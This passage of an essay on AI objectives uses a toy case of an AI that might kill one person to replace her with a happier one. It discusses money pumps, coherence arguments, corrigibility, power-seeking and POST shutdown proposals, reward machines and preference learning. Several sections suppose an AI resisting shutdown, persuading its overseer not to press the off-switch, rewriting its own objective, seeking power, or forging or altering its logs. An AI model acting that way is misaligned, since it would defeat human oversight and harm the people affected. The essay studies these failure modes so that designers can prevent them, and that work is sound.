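Counting only the living is even worse, because it gives the AI an incentive to kill people. Each person adds a positive amount inside the logarithm, so a larger population lowers $P$. A thousand people with 3 bits each give 3 − $\log_2$ 1,000, or about −7. If the AI kills all but one of them and drops the dead from the sum, $P$ rises to 3. Keeping the dead in at 0 bits removes this incentive, but then every new person will eventually die and lower the score permanently. The yearly penalty for death had the same problem with births. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, in very large settings, but they leave these open.

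They also describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over her lifetime and then combines the results across people. This is closer to counting welfare by whole lives, and its score can reflect Ann's loss. Suppose the AI looks at years three and four, ignores discounting, sets the other parameters to 1 and counts a dead person's power as 0 bits. If Ann lives, the score is 2. If Bea replaces her, Ann's lifetime figure falls to −1 and the combined score is about −1.1, even though Bea has more power than Ann had. The calculation must include the years after a death, however. If the AI left them out, Ann's sum for years three and four would be empty and the formula would give her infinite power.

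Heitzig and Potham prefer to combine people first, mostly for practical reasons. Doing so gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment, which they want for comparing generations and for comparing humans with AI. It also gives a yearly reward that standard learning methods can use.

An earlier version of the objective, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), does include one part of the past, the AI's promises. Its state records the AI's commitments, which permanently limit what the AI can do. People in the model plan for the worst action the AI has not ruled out. If Ann knows that the AI might kill her, she may give up plans that would otherwise succeed, so a binding promise to spare her can increase her power. Once the AI has made that promise, Bea's advantages no longer matter. But the AI has a reason to make it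 only if sparing Ann, with the promise in place, scores at least as well as replacing her.

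## Whether path-dependent objectives can be exploited or say nothing

Promises, lists of existing people and records of past killings all let an AI's choices depend on more than the state it will end up in. Building an AI this way faces two opposite objections. The first is that a trader could offer it a series of trades that returns it to where it started, but with less money. The second is that nothing it did could ever count as a mistake, because if any history may be better than any other, some objective will favour whatever it does.

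### Creating and cancelling Alice

A well-known money pump targets the common intuition that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway is good, but creating happy people is neutral. Suppose an AI has this intuition and controls whether Alice will ever exist. A trader offers it one cent to arrange a slightly happy life for her. Creating her is neutral, so the AI takes the cent. The trader then asks for a dollar to make her life very happy. Alice will now exist either way, so the AI considers this an improvement and pays. Finally, the trader offers another cent to call off her birth, and the AI accepts because her existence is neutral. Alice will not exist, just as at the start, but the AI has lost 98 cents.

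Giving new people less weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a very happy life for Alice is worth 2, but the AI divides this by 10 when deciding whether she will exist.

| Trade | AI's payment | Why the AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Create a slightly happy Alice | 0 | A new happy life has a little value |
| Make her very happy | pays 1 | She will exist anyway, and she gains almost 2 |
| Cancel her existence | receives 0.5 | Her existence counts for only 2 / 10 = 0.2 |
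| All three | loses 0.5 | |

Other weights have the same weakness. If new people have weight $w$ and the slightly happy life is worth $e$, the AI will pay anything below $2 - e$ for the improvement and will cancel Alice for anything above $2w$. The trader can profit whenever

$$2w < 2 - e, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w < 1 - \tfrac{e}{2}.$$

The trader can exploit any weight below 1 by starting Alice off barely happy, although at a weight of 0.9 the AI loses less than 0.2 per round. A weight of 1 prevents this, but it is the total view, under which the AI would kill Ann to gain two extra points.

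The person-affecting views that philosophers defend can mostly avoid exploitation. If all the trades happen before Alice's birth, presentists and necessitarians won't pay to improve her life, and actualists may refuse to cancel it. In the same case, an AI using Meacham's view won't create her if it foresees the chance to make her happier. Some of these ways of avoiding exploitation are hard to like. A presentist AI keeps its dollar only because it wouldn't spend even a cent to turn an unborn person's drab life into a wonderful one.

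### Remembering the earlier trades

An AI could instead keep the ordinary intuition and use its memory. It might refuse any trade that, combined with its earlier ones, would leave it worse off than if it had never traded. After paying 1 to improve the life planned for Alice, it would turn down an offer of 0.5 to cancel that plan. Another AI with the same values that started with a very happy Alice already planned would accept the 0.5. Some philosophers consider it irrational for preferences to depend on the past in this way. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) replies that designers needn't settle whether it is irrational. It is clearly possible to make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*, and an agent trained to do so can avoid money pumps.

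This memory protects the AI's money better than it protects Alice. If the trader raises the final offer from 0.5 to 1.1, the AI would end up 0.1 ahead, so it cancels her. The trader could also erase the AI's records, or buy the improvement from one AI and the cancellation from another.

The timing of the last trade matters too. Cancelling Alice before her conception only changes a plan, but cancelling her after her birth means killing her. The AI then doesn't return to where it started, because the world's history now includes her death. With a penalty of 5 for a killing, the AI refuses offers of 0.5 and 1.1. It would accept 6, since that exceeds the penalty plus the 0.2 it assigns to her existence. It would then have profited from a murder, so an AI that nobody can exploit may still kill someone if it is offered enough.

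### Objectives that change when somebody is born

Birth causes a further problem for a presentist AI, whose objective counts only people alive at the time. Before Alice is born, the AI accepts the cent in exchange for creating her. Once she is born, it counts her welfare, so it pays the dollar to make her happy and refuses to kill her. The people it originally counted are now 99 cents poorer, although the AI has not returned to its starting state. If it had foreseen this, it would have refused the cent or looked for a way to stop its objective from changing.

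Suppose Ann is the only person alive, and Cal will be born next year whatever the AI does. The AI has 100 doses of a medicine, each worth one point of welfare to whoever takes it. Once Cal is born, the AI will share the doses equally. That plan scores only 50 on the AI's present objective, because Cal's share doesn't count yet. If the AI rewrites its objective today so that it will never count anyone but Ann, she gets all 100 doses. The AI would give up as many as 49 doses to make that change. It could get the same result without changing its objective by giving Ann all the medicine before Cal is born.

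Hibbard's answer is to make the AI update its objective whether or not the update scores well. Another answer is to build the updates in from the start, so the AI already counts each person's welfare in every year she will be alive. Cal's 50 points then count today, and the AI has no reason to freeze anything. But this objective is the sum over moments, so Bea's future years also count today, and the AI kills Ann. A constraint against killing avoids this dilemma, because the score can count everybody from the start while killing stays forbidden.

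### The coherence argument and its missing premise

The worry about exploitation is part of a more general argument about intelligent agents. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sets it out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, which leaves him with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, because refusing every swap would have been strictly better. He argues that we can describe an agent that never follows a dominated strategy as maximising the expected value of some consistent utility function.

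The argument doesn't limit what the agent values. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget, must act as if each life had a consistent price in dollars. He can be just as consistent if he values a child as much as five grandparents. Consistency also doesn't determine whether killing a current patient to make room for a new one counts as saving a life.

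The post *there are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem proves that every agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The usual argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility relies on such theorems, together with the premise that advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his demonstrations are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

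Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018, which Steven Byrnes summarises in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Suppose the agent's utility function can rank whole histories of the universe. Then we can take any rule of behaviour $\pi$, however foolish, and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ follows } \pi,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

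An agent that follows $\pi$ always gets the maximum score, so a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser, and so is the diner who pays to go in circles. Byrnes imagines that the diner doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, which makes a penny a fair price for the entertainment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes more generally that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. AI Impacts also jokes about an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger, who isn't worried. Someone who flies out and back ends up where she started with less money, but she has had a holiday.

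So an AI that spares Ann and an AI that kills her can both be coherent. If this makes scoring histories empty, it makes scoring end states nearly as empty, because end states that include a complete record of the past differ whenever the routes to them differ. The pizza argument works only because it assumes that the diner cares about nothing but toppings.

Any behavior fits some possible objective, but choosing a specific objective rules some behavior out. The no-credit rule for Bea, for example, forbids many profitable murders, and anybody can check whether an AI obeys it. A designer also couldn't install an arbitrary $U_\pi$ by listing every case, because an AI that makes 300 yes-or-no choices has $2^{300}$ possible sequences of choices, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any objective that fits in a computer has to be a much shorter rule, and the AI's behavior can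 turn out to conflict with a short rule written in advance.

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply to Shah that if developers reward an AI for its results, training will weed out behaviour that wastes resources by going in circles. This is plausible, and much current training does reward results. But it makes the argument a prediction about what developers will build rather than a mathematical result, and developers could also reward or penalise how an AI gets its results.

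Competition might still favour AIs that care only about results. In one example, a class of teenagers plays a pretend stock market without caring about winning. They only want prices to hit funny numbers such as 69 and 666, so they pass up easy profits. One reply was that such players would soon run out of money, and anyone who traded coherently would then dominate the market. Byrnes similarly accepts that an AI that cares only about making paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about people. This gives Ann a reason to worry about which AIs gain influence, but it doesn't show that an objective protecting her is incoherent.

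### "Humans will remain in control"

Byrnes uses Shah's point to defend *corrigibility*, which he defines narrowly as letting people switch an AI off or change its goals. In his sketch, an AI rates each possible plan on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the two ratings, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

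The paperclip rating needs only a ranking of later states. Byrnes argues that the control rating needs more, because an AI could take power from people now and return it much later. People would then "ultimately wind up in control" without having remained in control. If we write 1 for each year people are in control and 0 for each year they aren't, a history in which they keep control might be 1, 1, 1, 1 and one in which they lose and regain it might be 1, 0, 0, 1, with the same final state.

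A commenter objected that this is still a preference about states, the preference that people are in control at every future moment. That is right if the objective can consider every moment and not just the distant future. A running total scores the two histories 4 and 2, so it prefers the one without the takeover, but enough paperclips could outweigh the two lost years. They could not do so under a rule that gives no credit after any loss of control, and this rule needs only one extra entry in the state, "people have lost control before". Neither rule does much for Ann if the yearly record shows only whether the occupant is in control, because on route B the occupant is in control every year, Ann in years one and two and Bea in years three and four.

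Other commenters questioned Byrnes about switching the AI off. He had suggested a ranking in which the best history is one where he doesn't press the off-switch, the next best is one where he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one where he presses it and the AI stays on. If these score 2, 1 and 0, an AI that expects him to press the switch gets 1 by obeying and 2 by talking him out of it. One commenter argued that people want the AI to turn off *if* they press the switch, and want their pressing to cause it to turn off. This condition is counterfactual, and a score for the actual history can't easily capture it because the score depends only on what happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. Byrnes replied that the ranking could also mark down histories in which the AI manipulates people. The commenter thought this might work, but saw a difficulty in an AI ranking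 histories that include its own reasoning about the ranking.

The longest complaint was that the proposal was vague. One critic wanted Byrnes to define the control rating mathematically for a toy world, and doubted that any weighting would leave the AI both safe and useful. The critic worried that a powerful optimiser might find plans that technically fit "humans remain in control" but nobody would want. The critic also suggested that the proposal might turn into something like human empowerment, which Heitzig and Potham have formalised. Their measure can increase when a more powerful person replaces a less powerful one. Byrnes answered that people pursue goals like "going to the football game" without being able to formalise them, and that he was rebutting a claim that this approach was doomed, not offering a finished plan.

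In 2025 he wrote that he was "somewhat more skeptical" of this line of research than when he developed the idea in a 2023 post, though he still defended the distinction between remaining in control and ending up in control. In June 2025 he published a post with "Technical alignment is hard" in its title. His doubts are about whether developers can get an AI to care about such a concept, which is a separate question from whether the concept makes sense.

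### Does scoring trajectories encourage power-seeking?

One of Byrnes's commenters claimed that, according to the AI researcher Alex Turner, preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. That would count against the idea that scoring trajectories is safer. Turner's results support the claim for some kinds of trajectory and contradict it for others.

Suppose, for example, that an AI can either shut down now or keep running and make one yes-or-no choice in each of the next ten years. Each choice has a visible effect, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories if it keeps running and one if it shuts down. Assume that the 1,024 histories end in 16 different final states and that shutting down leads to one. Now draw an objective at random by giving a random score to each history, if the objective scores whole trajectories, or to each final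 state, if it scores only end states.

| What the random objective scores | Items if the AI keeps running | Items if it shuts down | Chance that the best item requires running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| History of what the AI observes | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| History of observations and actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

In the last row, the objective also distinguishes the commands that the AI issues after shutdown, even though they have no effect. Staying on and shutting down then offer equally many possibilities to choose from, so the tendency to stay on disappears. Turner finds this pattern in much more general settings. Objectives based on states produce a moderate tendency to seek power, those based on histories of observations produce a strong one, and those based on histories that include actions produce none unless something else restricts the objective.

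So the commenter's claim is true of histories of observations, but it doesn't follow that adding actions to an objective makes an AI seek power. Designers also don't choose objectives at random, so the percentages in the table are irrelevant to an objective that heavily penalizes resisting shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly finds some truth in the idea that gaining power is useful for many other goals. But he argues that the idea may be of little use for prediction, since an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it.

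### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's proposal shows how a restriction on preferences over trajectories can rule out specific behaviour. He wants to train agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent is shut down. The agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and an eleven-step one, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

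His example is an agent that wants only paperclips and can either let people shut it down or give up one paperclip to resist. Resisting makes the agent much more likely to survive longer.

| | Chance of length 1 | Paperclips at length 1 | Chance of length 2 | Paperclips at length 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

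An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting yields 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it yields 1.2. A POST-agent compares the options separately at each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown is better at length 1, by 1 paperclip to 0, and at length 2, by 3 to 2. The only advantage of resisting is a higher chance of the longer trajectory, and the agent gives that no weight, so it allows shutdown.

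This step needs an extra assumption, which Thornley illustrates with free ice cream. If a spinning wheel picks your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you have no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between short and long lives shouldn't give anything up to change their probabilities. The proof covers cases in which resisting leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. Thornley proposes training such agents by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. He and his co-authors found that this worked well on some simple agents.

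POST protects the off-switch, but it doesn't protect Ann. Routes A and B both last four years, so a POST-agent can compare them, and if it prefers more welfare, it kills her. Thornley notes, however, that his condition resembles Ralf Bader's *same-number utilitarianism*, on which we can rank two populations only if they contain the same number of people. Over four years, route A contains one person and route B contains two. An AI that applied Bader's view to everyone who ever lives would have no preference between the routes, and if it then chose at random, it might still kill Ann.

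Thornley's reasoning can improve on the coin toss if no outcome is certain. Suppose that if the AI leaves Ann alone, there is a 10 percent chance that illness kills her after year two and Bea follows. If the AI tries to kill Ann, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the attempt lowers total welfare by 1 point whether or not it succeeds. If Ann is the only person who ever lives, total welfare is 40 if the AI leaves her alone and 39 if it tries to kill her and fails. If Bea follows, the totals are 42 if illness killed Ann and 41 if the AI did. An AI that compares outcomes only when they contain the same number of people leaves Ann alone. An AI that maximises total welfare tries to kill her, because the attempt raises the expected total from 40.2 to 40.8.

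That protection has gaps. For the same reason, the AI wouldn't give up even one point to cure Ann's illness, since the cure would only make the one-person outcome more likely. Suppose instead that a child will be born later if Ann lives but not if Bea replaces her. Both routes then contain two people, so the AI can compare their totals, and Ann is as replaceable as before.

### Judging steps and judging whole routes

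Most objections to basing ethics on trajectories assume that the steps are easy to judge. Stuart Armstrong's *Integral versus differential ethics* questions that assumption using the Repugnant Conclusion. Most people think it is good to add happy lives and not bad to share happiness more equally. But repeating these two steps can lead to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living.

For example, start with ten people at a welfare of 100. Add ten more at 50, then give all twenty 76, which is slightly above the average of 75. Repeat this each round, doubling the population by adding people at half the current welfare, then giving everyone the same proportion above the new average. Total welfare grows by 52 percent every round. After fifteen rounds there are 327,680 people, each with a welfare of about 1.6.

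Someone using *differential* reasoning accepts the result because every step looked fine. Someone using *integral* reasoning starts from the whole change, judges it terrible, and concludes that at least one step must have been wrong. An AI that checks only steps would go all the way to 1.6, just as an AI that checked only single acts could kill Ann through 200 small risks. An AI that checks whole routes would stop somewhere, but it would be hard to explain why round six was acceptable and round seven wasn't. In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, Armstrong admits that the stopping point is fairly arbitrary. He thinks person-affecting views run into trouble because they try to fix a problem with the whole route by changing the rules for steps. For AI, he suggests plausible rules for steps, which rules about the overall result can override.

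One commenter there proposed that the goodness of a population "isn't a state function", meaning that it depends on the population's history as well as on how well off everyone is now. This gives a non-arbitrary reason to stop. The original ten people fall from 100 to 76 in the first round alone, and an objective that takes their history into account can count that loss. It would judge a world that had always contained twenty people at 76 differently. Another commenter suspected that people make a simpler mistake, approving of each step without putting a number on it, and that if they used numbers, the steps and the total would have to agree. That holds for a running total, but it assumes that the value of a step doesn't depend on the steps before it, which is the point in dispute.

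### Choosing in stages

Perhaps the paradox arises only because philosophers insist on ranking populations from best to worst. Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, drops that assumption. He starts with a *choice function* $C$, which takes a set of options and returns the permissible ones, and he imposes a single condition on how it behaves:

$$C(S \cup T) = C\big(C(S) \cup C(T)\big).$$

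He calls this *Path Independence*. If you split a menu into two, pick the permissible options from each part and then choose among those, you get the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once, however you split it. The "path" here is the order in which someone considers the options, not the course of events in the world. An AI that gives each trajectory a fixed score and picks the highest-scoring one satisfies Path Independence, even if the score depends on every detail of the past.

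Path Independence even allows some option-dependence. For example, it is compatible with Meacham's judgement that creating someone at welfare level 5 becomes wrong when creating her at level 10 is also an option, while creating nobody remains permissible.

It is not compatible with the usual judgements about adding people. Consider three populations:

- A has ten people at 100.
- A+ has the same ten at 100 and 10,000 more people at 1.
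- E has 10,010 people at 1.2, which is a higher total than in A+ and perfectly equal.

Most people would say that A+ is permissible when the only alternative is A, since it just adds lives worth living. Between A+ and E, only E is permissible. Between A and E, only A is permissible, because choosing E would be repugnant. If we choose from all three in stages, whether A+ is permissible depends on the order. If we start with A+ and E, we keep E and then reject it in favour of A, so A+ is impermissible. If we start with A and E, we keep A, and A+ is then permissible alongside it. We must therefore reject at least one of these judgements or Path Independence.

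The philosopher Johann Frick would keep the judgements. In his view, A+ is acceptable when the alternative is A, but unjust when E is also available, because the people at 1 could then have had more. When all three are available, only A is permissible. Stewart points out that this violates Path Independence, since removing E, which is impermissible anyway, makes A+ permissible again. Frick adds that someone who knows all three options will become available should treat them as one menu from the start, which protects such an agent from money pumps.

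Stewart also raises the emptiness objection in a new form. On one reading of Frick, each menu has its own ranking. But we can fit any pattern of choices this way, by inventing a ranking for each menu that puts what the agent chose above what it didn't. Shah's construction does the same with histories instead of menus. A theory has definite content only if it includes rules that connect one menu to another. Stewart describes a weaker pair of rules that would fit Frick's choices. A permissible option must stay permissible when other options are removed, and if an option is the only permissible one on one menu and is permissible on another, it must be permissible when the menus are combined. Under these rules, the rankings behind the choices may no longer be transitive, which many philosophers would find harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion.

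Meacham's view has the same pattern as Frick's. In the earlier example, the options were ten people at 10, the same ten plus ten more at 5, or all twenty at 9. Meacham permits either of the first two when they are the only options, but requires the first when all three are available. An AI that applied his view by eliminating plans in stages could therefore get different answers depending on the order in which it compared them. If it compared the two larger populations first, it would keep the twenty people at 9 and then reject them for the ten people at 10. If it first compared the ten people at 10 with the twenty at 9, it would reject the twenty, and could then go on to create ten extra people at 5 who might have had 9. Anyone who controlled the order in which plans reached the AI could influence which people it created. The AI could avoid this by comparing every plan at once, but a planner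 in a complicated world has to discard most plans before seeing the rest.

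## Representing a history-dependent objective and learning it from comparisons

A planner can safely discard plans early if, at each moment, it has all the information that the score of the remaining steps depends on. Under a history-dependent objective, that information includes part of the past, so a designer has to decide what the AI should remember about Ann. If the objective comes from people's judgements, a reward model also has to learn from those judgements how the past affects the score.

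### A memory for Ann's world

If the ordinary state records only the welfare of whoever lives there, Bea at 11 looks the same in routes B and C. A reward machine can still apply the rule that gives no credit for Bea's years if the AI killed Ann, because it can tell the routes apart using a memory with three settings.

| Memory setting | When it starts | Points for each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is alive | On the first day | The occupant's welfare |
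| Ann died, and the AI did not kill her | Ann dies without a lethal injection | The occupant's welfare |
| The AI killed Ann | Ann dies from the AI's lethal injection | 0 |

Once the machine enters the second or third setting, it stays there. If $w_t$ is the occupant's welfare in year $t$ and $u_t$ is the memory setting, the score is

$$V = \sum_t r(w_t, u_t), \qquad r(w,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \text{ is "the AI killed Ann"},\\ w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

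Route A scores 40, route B scores 10 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 20, and route C scores 10 + 10 + 11 + 11 = 42. The history-dependent rule gives the same scores, but each year's points now depend only on that year's welfare and memory setting. The machine has to store whether Ann was alive, because the same injection kills her if she was alive and does nothing if she had already died.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes the general form as a set of memory states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. If the AI's state includes the memory, designers can use standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward to expect from each action in each state.

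The machine needs a reliable report of events. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) lists a source of event labels as the main requirement for using reward machines. Suppose the labels catch a killing with probability $q$ and record it as an illness otherwise. If Bea's life contains $b$ points, killing Ann has an expected score of $20 + (1-q)b$, so the AI kills her if

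$$b > \frac{20}{1-q}.$$

With perfect labels, no replacement could be good enough to outweigh killing Ann. If the labels catch 90 percent of killings, a Bea with more than 200 points would outweigh it, and if they catch 99 percent, she would need more than 2,000. The rule's main advantage over a one-off charge therefore depends on labels that never miss a killing.

Writing the machine and its labels by hand can also be daunting, according to Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026). *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* shows what data on an agent's raw states and policy is enough to infer a machine without seeing any rewards or labels, and tests the method in small grid worlds. In Ann's world, inferring the machine would presumably require data on how a well-behaved agent acts after a killing and after a death from illness, since a memory can't be inferred from behaviour it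 never affects.

The AI still needs the memory after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) studies agents whose state includes the reward they have accumulated so far. Such an agent cannot follow its policy unless something keeps supplying that total, and the paper suggests that a learned model of the rewards could supply it. Similarly, if nobody updates the entry about Ann after deployment, the AI will always treat Bea as an innocent successor.

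Some designs limit memory to save computation. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026), the state contains only the last $m$ steps. If the no-credit rule used such a state, the record of a killing would drop out after $m$ years, so Bea would earn nothing for $m$ years and 11 a year after that. Over $n$ years, her total would exceed Ann's if $11(n-m) > 10n$, or $n > 11m$. An AI with a five-year memory would therefore kill Ann if it planned more than 55 years ahead.

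A designer can also use the memory to penalize violations so heavily that no reward can outweigh them. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 design by Sootla and colleagues in which the state tracks a safety budget, and the reward is minus infinity once the agent has overspent it. With a budget of zero killings, no amount of welfare can justify killing Ann. But any plan with even a tiny chance of killing someone then has an expected score of minus infinity, so careful driving scores the same as reckless driving. The 2026 paper instead uses a bounded penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

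### What 17 kinds of objective can express

Subramani and colleagues work out how much this kind of memory adds. They compare their 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies each can produce. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One way of specifying objectives can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs.

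Reward machines can express every objective that Markov rewards can, and more, while functions of whole trajectories can express every objective that reward machines can, and more. The proof that reward machines can't express some of the objectives that trajectory functions can uses the fact that a tiny change in a policy can change its expected score under a reward machine only by a tiny amount.

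This matters for a rule such as "never kill anyone". Suppose an AI looks after an endless series of occupants and each year kills the current one with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, it never kills, but if $\varepsilon$ is even one in a billion, it will almost certainly kill somebody eventually. An objective that gives 1 for never killing and 0 otherwise therefore scores the policy with $\varepsilon = 0$ at 1 and all the others at 0. A reward machine cannot produce this ranking because it discounts later years. If it gives every policy with a positive $\varepsilon$ the same score, it must also give that score to the policy that never kills.

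*Linear temporal logic*, which builds statements from words such as "always" and "eventually", can express the rule. But each statement is either true or false of a trajectory, so the logic can only pass or fail a trajectory, as Nozick's test can only pass or fail a distribution. It cannot rank making Ann happier first, leaving her alone second and killing her third. A third option, the long-run average reward per step, allows finer grades but is unaffected by anything that happens only in the early years. A penalty of a million for killing Ann shrinks to zero when averaged over an endless future.

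Subramani and colleagues also show that a single sum can encode a whole trajectory. Suppose there are two kinds of step, worth 1 and 2, and each step counts one tenth as much as the one before. Steps worth 1, 1, 2 and 1 then total 1.121, and the digits list the steps in order. Because the total identifies the trajectory, a function applied to it can assign each trajectory any score the designer likes. Applying an arbitrary function to a sum of Markov rewards is therefore exactly as expressive as scoring whole trajectories. They acknowledge that this relies on unlimited precision, which real computers don't have.

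Even a function that scores whole trajectories cannot express some objectives about probabilities. Suppose a designer wants Ann to have at least a 99 percent chance of surviving and doesn't care how far above 99 percent it is. If trajectories in which she survives score higher than those in which she dies, a 99.9 percent chance has a higher expected score than a 99 percent chance. If they score the same, a 50 percent chance has the same expected score as a 99 percent chance. The designer has to apply the threshold to her chance of survival under the policy instead of to individual trajectories.

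Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms they compare is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone. If that state contains no record of Ann, such a policy cannot treat routes B and C differently in year three, even if the objective distinguishes them. Some of the paper's results change for policies that can use the past.

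### The smallest memory an objective needs

Haskell starts from a given history-dependent preference and asks how little of the past the decision maker has to remember. In his construction, two histories can share one memory entry if they meet three conditions:

1. The physical state is the same now.
2. Every plan for the future has the same value after either history.
3. The two histories still meet these conditions after any further step that happens to both.

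Grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that lets the decision maker evaluate plans step by step. Haskell proves that any other memory that works can be reduced to this one by discarding distinctions. He also proves that, under further conditions, planning backwards from the last period with this memory gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history. His decision makers choose how much to consume over a limited number of periods, but we can apply the same test to Ann's world.

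| Rule | What the AI must remember, besides who is alive now and how well off they are |
|---|---|
| Sum over moments | Nothing |
| 5 once for each killing | Nothing |
| No credit after a killing | Whether the AI killed Ann |
| 5 a year for each person the AI has killed | How many people it has killed |
| Yearly gap from each person's best year | The best year of each living person, and the sum of the best years of the dead |

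If each year can go in ten different ways, a century has $10^{100}$ possible histories, but the no-credit rule sorts all those with Bea alive today into just two groups. The last row shows that the test can also discard details a designer might have kept. If two dead people had best years of 10 and 20, the rule subtracts 30 a year, just as it would if both had reached 15. Unless the AI can bring one of them back, it needs to remember only the total, not each person's best year.

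An AI can sometimes make the right choices with even less. For people already killed, the fourth rule subtracts the same amount from every available plan, so their number never affects what the AI should do next. Haskell's test keeps the number because it compares a plan's value after different histories, whereas an AI only has to choose among plans that start from its actual history.

The test has to cover what the AI may do as well as what it values. Haskell notes that if the available choices depend on some further part of the past, the state must include that part too. One example is the tally of risks the AI has already imposed on Ann. Haskell also assumes that the decision maker always agrees with their future self. A presentist AI that expects to start counting Cal after his birth violates this assumption, so a better memory would not remove its incentive to rewrite its objective.

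### What is left of the distinction between states and trajectories

If the final state can include any record of the past, an end-state objective can represent any trajectory objective. In Ann's world, adding the memory setting and the points so far to the state is enough. At the end of year four, the AI reads the total from the final state and gets 40, 20 or 42. Conversely, a trajectory objective can ignore everything except the final state. Asking whether an objective scores states or trajectories therefore isn't very useful unless we also specify what the states contain.

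A better question is which histories an objective treats as the same. To protect Ann, the objective has to distinguish route B from route C, and a single yes-or-no entry may do that better than a final state that includes the position of every grain of dust in her old room.

Where the record is kept also matters. An AI could forge a death register kept in the world, just as it could forge declarations of consent. A log that counts each step as it happens, on a computer the AI cannot reach, is harder to falsify. Calling the log a "trajectory" doesn't protect it, though, and an AI that gains access to the log has the same reason to alter it as it had to forge the register.

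For option-dependent objectives such as Comparativism, the designer would have to store the available options as well as a record of events.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Designers can try to learn the rule for Ann from people instead of writing it by hand. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated agent to do backflips this way, because a good backflip is easier to recognise than to define. The standard method has four steps.

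1. Raters watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer.
2. A reward model $\hat r$, usually a neural network, gives a number to each step in each clip, and the designers add up the numbers.
3. The designers adjust the model until the differences between these sums match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the AI to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

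If the two clips have sums $S_1$ and $S_2$, the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^{i}, a_t^{i}).$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. A difference of 0 gives a chance of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of about 2.2 gives 90 percent. To fit the model, designers minimise a loss that grows when the model gives a low probability to what a rater chose. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first clip and the model predicts $P$, the average loss is

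$$L = -p\ln P - (1-p)\ln(1-P),$$

which is lowest when $P = p$.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses this as its standard framework. Raters compare whole clips, but the second step assumes that a clip's value is the sum of the values of its steps, so the method learns to score individual steps rather than whole trajectories. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods build in this assumption by giving the model one step at a time.

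### Why the model can be stuck at 50 percent

Suppose raters compare route A with a version of route B in which Bea is as happy as Ann. The model's features contain only the occupant's welfare, not who lives there or what the AI did, so each clip is represented as four years at 10. Both clips therefore get the same total, four times the model's score for a year at 10. The difference is zero, so the model must predict a 50 percent chance that raters prefer route A.

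Now suppose 90 percent of the raters prefer that Ann survive. The model's loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.5 - 0.1\ln 0.5 = 0.693,$$

while a model that could predict 90 percent would achieve

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325.$$

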